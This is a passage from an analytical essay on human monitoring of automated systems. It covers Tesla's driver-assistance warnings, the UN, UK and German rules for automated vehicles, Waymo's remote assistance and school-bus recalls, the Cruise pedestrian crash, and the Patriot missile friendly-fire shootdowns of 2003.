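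Even a fair comparison would not show whether customers monitor well. Suppose one version of the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its drivers miss one error in 100. A better version makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have come to trust it and miss one in 10. With either version, cars crash once every million miles. Tesla could truthfully call the second version as safe as the first, although its drivers would be ten times as likely to miss an error.

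### Whether a warning can assign the duty

Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. This warning partly restates a duty every driver already has, which is to watch the road, and buying Autopilot does not remove that duty. McGee did not need the warning to know that he should not search for a phone at that speed.

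However, supervising the software is an additional job, and customers cannot learn from traffic law what it involves. They need to know, for example, that glare can blind the cameras and that nudging the wheel can switch off the automatic steering. Köhler's comparison with police dogs applies well here, because someone who sold a dog that ignored commands could not excuse himself by pointing to a warning on the lead.

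Customers also weigh a warning against everything else the company tells them. Critics say the name "Full Self-Driving" has lulled people into leaving the driving to the car. In 2022 California passed a law that in effect banned Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Experience can mislead drivers too. A driver whose car has stopped at a thousand red lights in a row has good reason to expect it to stop at the next one, and the company knows this when it writes the warning.

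Manufacturers object that this makes them answerable for other people's recklessness. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association argued in the Benavides appeal that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent such recklessness. The objection has some force, because people also drop phones in cars without automation, and nobody expects the maker to stop them from looking down. But an ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane if its driver looks away, which gives her an immediate reason to look up. Autosteer removes that reason, so a company that sells it has a stronger duty to guard against inattention than one that sells an ordinary car.

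To make the duty to monitor fair, Tesla would have to explain the system's particular weaknesses as well as tell drivers to pay attention. The car would have to let drivers correct the steering without switching the system off, and its attention checks would have to reflect, at least partly, their readiness to act. The system also should not operate where those checks are too weak for the danger. The recall moved some way towards this, mainly through better alerts and the threat of suspension.

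None of these measures can give the driver more time to react. If drivers usually can't tell that FSD has missed a red light until 1.4 seconds before the last chance to stop, many attentive drivers will fail to stop in time, and it would be unfair to blame them. Tesla would then have to make the car show earlier what it is about to do, for example by displaying which signal it has detected, or take responsibility for the error.

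## Automated cars whose occupants need not watch the road

A Tesla owner who uses Full Self-Driving still has to watch the road. At Levels 3 and 4, the law can exempt the people in the car from this duty. The car then does part of the monitoring, and people who may be hundreds of kilometres away, such as a remote assistant, the company's safety staff or a regulator, do another part. Few of these people watch any one car continuously.

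### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers *automated lane keeping systems*, contains the most detailed rules for alert-based supervision. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. The systems may drive at up to 130 km/h, but only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. An active system must handle every situation, including its own failures. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

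National traffic law determines what the driver may do while the car drives itself. The regulation assumes that she might be using the car's screens for something other than driving, since it requires the screens to stop showing such content when she has to take over. The car tells her to take over by issuing a *transition demand*, for example if it detects a fault or reaches roadworks or the end of the motorway.

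| Seconds after the demand | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suspends whatever she was watching and keeps driving |
| 4 at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 at the earliest | Begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, switching on its hazard lights and normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| At standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until somebody drives it away |

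At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds after the demand. Braking at the normal limit takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the driver never responds, the car will stop 19 seconds after the demand at the earliest, about half a kilometre further on. After a severe failure the car may begin to stop at once.

The driver need not watch the road, but she must stay able to take over, so the car monitors her. It must detect at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not, it warns her, and if she still does nothing, it must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. If she falls asleep just after passing the check, both steps take as long as the regulation allows, and the car starts to stop ten seconds after the demand, it will have driven for 55 seconds with nobody awake at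 the wheel. At 130 km/h it covers about two kilometres in that time, so the system is safe only if the car can drive safely without her for at least 55 seconds.

The regulation also aims to prevent accidental disengagement, a problem that NHTSA found with Tesla's Autosteer. The off switch must guard against unintended use, for instance by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure the driver has control of the steering when the system turns off.

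The car continuously checks itself for failures and loss of sensor range but, like other alarms, this check may miss errors in how the software interprets a scene. The regulation is meant to make such errors rare by requiring testing before approval and restricting the system to motorway-type roads.

### Britain's division of duties

British law is more specific about who takes over the driver's duties. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can step in immediately. A car that needs a human to monitor it in real time, as the strong version requires, is therefore not legally self-driving.

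The government authorises particular features of a vehicle. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, and whether it needs a *user-in-charge*. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because the feature is engaged.

If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge is reading, she commits no offence, because she has immunity for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* mentions exceptions, such as using a vehicle in a dangerous state. She can also lose her immunity by failing to take over within the time a transition demand allows.

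The *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for the driving. Slaughter and May explain that this company is also responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. This duty seems to imply review over time, since the company can hardly fulfil it without finding out how its vehicles perform.

Some features need no user-in-charge, so the passengers may be asleep or the vehicle may be empty. A licensed operator must then oversee the vehicle as well, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The operator has general responsibility for problems on the journey. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* adds that both companies will have to supply information under the new scheme. If the shuttle bus ran as such a service, its company would need to be able to find out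 that the bus had broken down on a level crossing, but it could leave the operator's desk empty for parts of the journey if it had a reliable way of raising the alarm.

The Act also requires the government to arrange for monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform in general, and lets it suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The law therefore gives identified bodies both a duty to monitor and the power to act on what they find, which is close to the moderate version of the thesis. The Act's benchmark is safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, since that average includes people who are tired or drunk.

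Most of this is still a plan. In a summary updated in September 2026, Carrilho writes that full implementation depends on further regulations and that the government is aiming for 2027. Britain has divided the duties unusually clearly, but nobody yet knows how well companies will carry them out.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describe the German approach as having no driver, no remote driving, and "technical supervision".

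The technical supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and activate driving manoeuvres for it (Library of Congress, 2021). The vehicle's registered keeper has this role but may delegate it.

Suppose the shuttle bus comes up behind a broken-down lorry and can pass it only by crossing a solid white line. Under the provision that Fischer (2025) quotes, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must first put itself into a minimal-risk state and then propose manoeuvres to the supervisor. She reviews the information from the bus and approves or refuses the manoeuvre, and the bus does the steering. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate for that manoeuvre and a switch for the rest of the journey.

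The law does not require the supervisor to watch constantly. Her duties mostly begin with a signal, such as a proposed manoeuvre or a warning that the bus should be taken out of operation. This is again alert-based supervision, but done remotely and possibly for several vehicles. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the keeper must also store data whenever she intervenes, so somebody can check later whether she judged well.

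### A UN regulation for driverless systems

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. Governments normally have six months to object before a UN regulation comes into force, so Regulation No. 185 was unlikely to apply before 2027.

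Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that both instruments require the manufacturer to make a *safety case* rather than meet a single pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation also sets up monitoring and reporting after deployment, to promote safety over the vehicle's life.

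The main change from a one-off approval is that someone has to keep checking whether the argument that justified selling the car is still sound. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Waymo's remote assistants

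Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, runs cars with no employee inside. When a car's software cannot confidently choose what to do, it can contact a *remote assistant*. Waymo says these assistants give advice "but do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Only a special response team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car.

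The car initiates contact with support staff. *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, a Particle.news summary of the company's letter to Senator Ed Markey, adds that the car may reject their advice and that staff do not passively watch live video. By this description, an ordinary assistant cannot deactivate a moving car, a power that German law requires a technical supervisor to have.

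In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, including the response team, for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*. That is one person for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The company also reported over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is about one hour for every 34 rides, or less than two minutes per ride. Waymo would need many more assistants to watch every journey.

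About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo was the only company Markey questioned that used overseas staff. Chinese regulators have required more people per car. A post reproduced in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says that China long required one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule.

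An alert does not help if the person who receives it answers wrongly. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing. The car prompted an assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. She answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but does not say what the assistant could see or why she got it wrong.

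The car had already stopped, as the law required, and it started moving again because of the human assistant's answer. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the car moved, which may have made passing look normal. The alert worked, but the assistant misjudged how to intervene. Adding more assistants would help only if the mistake came from haste or overload.

A remote assistant can usually help only after an emergency. Later that month, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. According to Waymo's statement in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver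 would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, a human driver would not have been safer here, even while watching the road.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla took the opposite approach when it opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025. A company employee, called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat of each car, where she could watch the road and stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. In September Tesla moved the monitors into the driver's seat for trips that used motorways. The change makes sense because a sudden stop is a reasonable response to many errors on a city street but may cause a crash on a motorway. In Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, employees sat in the driver's seat from the beginning.

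In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some Austin passengers with no monitor in the car, starting with a few cars and keeping monitors in the rest of the fleet. This is a cautious way to begin, provided that Tesla compares the two groups properly. A monitor who brakes for a child prevents a crash that would have revealed a fault in the software, so crash counts alone make the supervised cars' software look better than it is. Tesla would also need to know what each supervised car would have done if its monitor had not intervened.

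Remote staff also have more to do when nobody in the car is monitoring it. Senator Markey's office, which questioned Tesla and six other companies, argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. Its summary of the findings (2026) describes inconsistent safety practices across the companies and a lack of openness about them.

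### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. It dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, before stopping again.

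A person in the driver's seat would very probably have known not to drive on with someone under the car. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that one of the car's cameras had shown the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognize that she was there. The dragging lasted only seconds, so a remote assistant would hardly have had time to understand the video and respond.

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging overnight. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company also hired, reported that more than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met regulators the next day. At those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it saw the full footage only on 13 October.

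On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay penalties over its incomplete reports to federal authorities, and at the end of that year General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

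Monitoring took one night, but the decision that the cars should come off the road took three weeks. A regulator made that decision, after Cruise had left out the most important fact. Cruise estimated that a similar crash could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a company that waited for a second case to show a pattern might have had to wait for years. A reviewer therefore sometimes has to judge from a single event.

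### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began in August 2025, when a software update changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo gives this explanation and most of the early dates below in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

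| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| During October | Waymo's engineers analyse a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
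| 20 November | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about 19 violations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a formal recall |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA says it is examining whether the fix worked |

Waymo decided to fix the fault 38 days after the first known case and finished installing the fix after 56 days. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, although only a tiny part of that was near a school bus. The cars hit no one in the incidents that Waymo attributes to the fault.

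Waymo says its own monitoring detected the violations first, but cameras on the school buses also recorded them, and the Austin district reported them to the police. The district could show what had happened without asking Waymo for data, but it could not stop the cars. It asked Waymo to keep them off the road when pupils were travelling, and told Reuters in December that the company had refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

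NHTSA had more power. On 24 November the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board made its decision eight days later. The records do not show whether the email influenced the decision.

The district and Waymo both knew that cars were passing buses, and they disagreed mainly about when to intervene. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's claim that its update had made the cars better than people in such situations. Waymo's board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. The district wanted the cars to obey the law. Both could have been right about the facts, because human drivers set a low standard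 here. On 12 January, a Waymo car and five vehicles with human drivers passed the bus in Austin.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, asks what criteria a company should use to take its cars off the road when it has proof that they are breaking traffic law. He notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars. These drivers would have had an easier job than the people in the vigilance experiments, because they would have known what to look for and could have worked only at the start and end of the school day.

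The first fix did not end the violations. The district said that five took place in November, after Waymo had updated its software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, but that cannot explain the later cases. Austin had counted 23 violations by late January, according to Blad, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it knows of happened after the fix.

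The remote assistant's mistake shows how this can happen. Waymo had corrected one reason why its cars drove on, but in January a car drove on for a different reason. Engineers who check only whether the original fault is gone may conclude that the problem is solved, so they also have to keep counting how many buses the cars pass.

Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. A count of how many school buses Waymo's cars met, and how many of those they passed, would be better evidence.

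### Does a safe car need anyone to watch it?

There is a fairly strong case that nobody need watch a sufficiently safe car. People are poor at long, uneventful watches, and the better the car, the less there is to see. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 5,000 buses shared among 3,000 cars, a monitor sitting in one car would have met fewer than two a week. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault cover about seven weeks, or one for every 2,900 buses at that rate. The monitor could therefore have expected to wait more than 30 years to see a violation that led to a citation, or about three years to see any violation if there were ten times as many violations as citations. Waymo's reviewers, who had records from the whole fleet, found the pattern in weeks.

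An attentive monitor might have stopped the first car that drove past a bus, but review came too late to do so. Whether to accept such early errors depends on how much harm they could do and how many of them a tired human would catch. Leaving out the monitor seems defensible for a car that brakes well for pedestrians even when it wrongly passes a bus, but much less so for a new kind of car or one with a known fault near schools.

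But "sufficiently safe" describes a car with particular software on particular roads. An update to the part of Waymo's software that predicted other traffic made its cars worse at dealing with school buses, and nobody in the taxi could have known. In June 2026 the company recalled its software again, for 3,871 vehicles that might drive into construction zones on motorways, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Until somebody found it, each of these faults was a latent control gap of the kind Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe.

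Crash statistics alone cannot show that a car remains safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its fleet's rate is lower, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. At Waymo's four million miles a week, this would take more than a year, and the company would have changed the software several times before then. Reviewers have to rely on warning signs that occur more often than deaths, such as hard braking or passing a stopped bus, and somebody has to decide which signs matter and how many are too many.

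Software can do much of the counting, and the cameras on Austin's buses already monitor the automated cars. Deciding how to respond to the count is harder to automate, because it means weighing a risk to children against the value of the service. At both companies, the people who first made this decision worked for the business that would lose money if the cars stopped. Cruise's regulator learned the decisive fact 11 days late, and NHTSA first heard about the school buses from the media. If companies are to decide first whether their cars are still safe, regulators need the same data soon enough to overrule them.

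## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though their crews were watching the displays and could stop an engagement. By contrast, when a driverless Waymo passes a stopped school bus, usually nobody who could stop it is watching.

A Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its main parts are a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system, according to *Patriot*, a guide by the think tank CSIS. The US Army first wanted it for defence against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its ability to destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

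### From radar signal to launch

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how a battery engages a target. He is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems.

1. The radar detects an object, which the software follows as a *track* (a radar term that has nothing to do with the tracking condition).
2. The software classifies the track as an aircraft or a type of missile. It uses the flight profile and whether the object answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, a coded question that friendly aircraft answer automatically.
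3. The classification appears on the crew's screen as a symbol.
4. The crew add what they know from elsewhere and apply the rules of engagement.
5. The battery fires or holds its fire.
6. If it has fired, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

The two operating modes differ at the fifth step. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it, which makes the operator a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which makes the operator a switch.

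Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, so the Army's original guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step, and in 1991 crews began using the mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

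### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the dead as Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an *anti-radiation missile*, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

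The software wrongly classified a Tornado coming in to land as an anti-radiation missile. This happened because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the aircraft happened to fit those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version of IFF, was working, and a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. But the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled both modes.

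The crew were also without their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered it likely that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before launching a missile.

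On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. He either did not know this or did not remember it at that moment. A launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker, which switched on in flight to search for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18C instead.

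The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala. In his last e-mail home, he listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

The standby arrangement left the final decision to a person, but it also meant that an order to prepare to fire made the battery fire. The tactical director needed to know the system's state as well as what was happening around it, as did the Tesla drivers who did not realize that Autosteer had switched off.

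Investigators disagreed about how far to blame the soldiers. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. In White's case, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News) reports that it found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias and says both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If he is right, the reprimand would have made the director a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for other people's decisions about modes and training. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the press he did not hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation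 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### Wrong data, little time and taught trust

Three different things went wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

The data on the screen were wrong. Even a fully attentive crew would have learned from the symbol only that the software had classified something as a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises. The board also noted that real targets were rare. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

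With numbers like these, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the software recognized all nine missiles and mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate). It would raise 41 false alarms, so only 9 of its 50 missile reports, or 18 per cent, would be correct. For half its reports to be correct, it could make this mistake at most once in about 4,600 sorties.

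The crew also had only one minute to doubt the symbol, think of a way to check it, reach someone through a radio relay and act on the answer. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. But part of the time pressure came from doctrine, which taught crews to engage early. The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew would then not have had to identify it themselves, though waiting could have killed them if it had been a real missile.

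The third failure was in training. The Army taught its crews to trust the system, although people usually develop automation bias without being taught. The British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms. Hawley blames training by "rote drills" and says that after 1991 the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a passage from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* which says that the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training.

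Fixing only one of these failures might have achieved little. A crew that doubts the system can hesitate, but without another source of information it cannot find out whether the symbol is right. Even with good communications, a crew that has learned to assume the system is always right may never use them to check.

The Army had some warning. Hawley reports anecdotal accounts of near misses in 1991, and in 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. A technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Ding adds that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. The crews were monitoring in real time, as the strong version of the thesis requires, so such monitoring cannot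 be enough for meaningful control. The Army also had results from review over time, but did too little with them.

### Watching a screen and watching the sky

The British inquiry describes the crew as monitoring for Iraqi missiles, which means they were using the machine to watch the sky. To monitor the machine itself, they would have had to find out whether it needed correcting, and for that they needed something to compare with its display. Everything on the screen came from the same source, so they could watch it closely and still not discover the mistake.

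Under Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, the crew had the same problem. They had causal power but lacked epistemic access. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a crew that relied only on the display would have had no causal responsibility for the outcome.

Useful information did exist outside the display. Each of the following could have given a supervisor a reason to doubt the symbol:

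- Headquarters, radar aircraft and warships had other views of the airspace.
- The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, so a crew who knew these could have recognized a landing aircraft.
- Intelligence about Iraq's weapons could have shown how likely an anti-radiation missile was.
- Engineers could have warned crews about the conditions in which Patriot radars produce ghost tracks.

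The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume systems were sharing such information, when the links between them were often missing. It wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

More information helps only if it does not share the display's errors. According to NBC News, two batteries misidentified White's aircraft. Agreement between two radars is normally reassuring, but not if they are interfering with each other. In the invented example above, an independent check that caught 19 of every 20 false alarms would reduce the 41 false alarms to about two, while a second screen fed by the same software would leave all 41.

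The outside information sometimes came from a person. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described a computer creating false targets while its operators wondered what was real. The Register (2004) quotes an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting, "Don't shoot!" He got the crew's attention, but a warning delivered in person is not a reliable safeguard.

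Aircrews faced a similar uncertainty about the batteries. In the days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, though nobody was hurt. His warning receiver had correctly shown that a radar was targeting him, but not whose it was.

### Is the pattern general?

Bode and Watts catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems. They also studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft: Patriot and three that had shot down airliners. They argue that as machines have taken over more tasks, operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex". In their view, states have come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to.

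| Airliner | Killed | What the crew took it for | Time to decide | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, shot down by the USS Vincennes in 1988 | 290 | An Iranian F-14 fighter | About 4 minutes | The ship's system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported it descending |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014 | 298 | Probably a Ukrainian military transport | Unknown | The launcher was operating alone, probably without civilian air traffic data |
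| Ukraine International 752, shot down by Iran in 2020 | 176 | A cruise missile, according to Iran | About 10 seconds | The crew could not reach their superiors |

The Malaysian and Ukrainian cases resemble the Tornado, since in each a crew probably lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The Vincennes fits less well because its computer had the right altitude and the crew misread or misreported it. Ding attributes this partly to a display that did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate it themselves by comparing readings during combat. A crew can therefore fail because the machine is wrong or because they cannot read correct information from it, and more distrust of the machine would have helped only with the first problem.

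Bode and Watts chose these four disasters because they had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. A catalogue of automated features also omits the occasions when an operator held fire and spared an airliner. The cases do show that supervision has failed across different systems, armies and decades. More recently, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

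Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control of a particular attack. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decision instead of simply trusting it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado arguably met none of these conditions, although they were at their posts and could have held their fire.

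### The cost of waiting

Soldiers can reply that missile defence is too fast for fuller human judgement, and that hesitation also kills. During the 1991 war, an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery from intercepting it. Crew hesitation did not cause the failure, but the attack shows how many people one missed missile can kill. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who checked each one could be overwhelmed.

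The results in 2003 partly support this reply. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements of enemy missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles killed anyone on the coalition side. Patriots killed three friendly airmen, so the batteries saved lives on balance if the nine missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people in total.

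But that compares Patriot as the Army used it with no Patriot at all. A fairer comparison is with batteries that had narrower criteria, working communications and crews who expected false alarms. These might have stopped the same nine missiles with fewer friendly-fire losses. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired under a separate rule about anti-radiation missiles, not as part of the defence against ballistic missiles. The board thought such an automatic system would be needed against a heavy attack, and nine missiles in a month was far from that.

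The reply is therefore strong for a barrage of ballistic missiles but weak for a single doubtful track among thousands of friendly aircraft. Even for a barrage, people can decide beforehand which criteria the software should use and when to switch on automatic mode. They can do this well only if they have learned from earlier use where the system makes mistakes.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so neither the rule's safety nor its effect on missile defence was tested. The rule was still in force when Hawley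 wrote in 2017.

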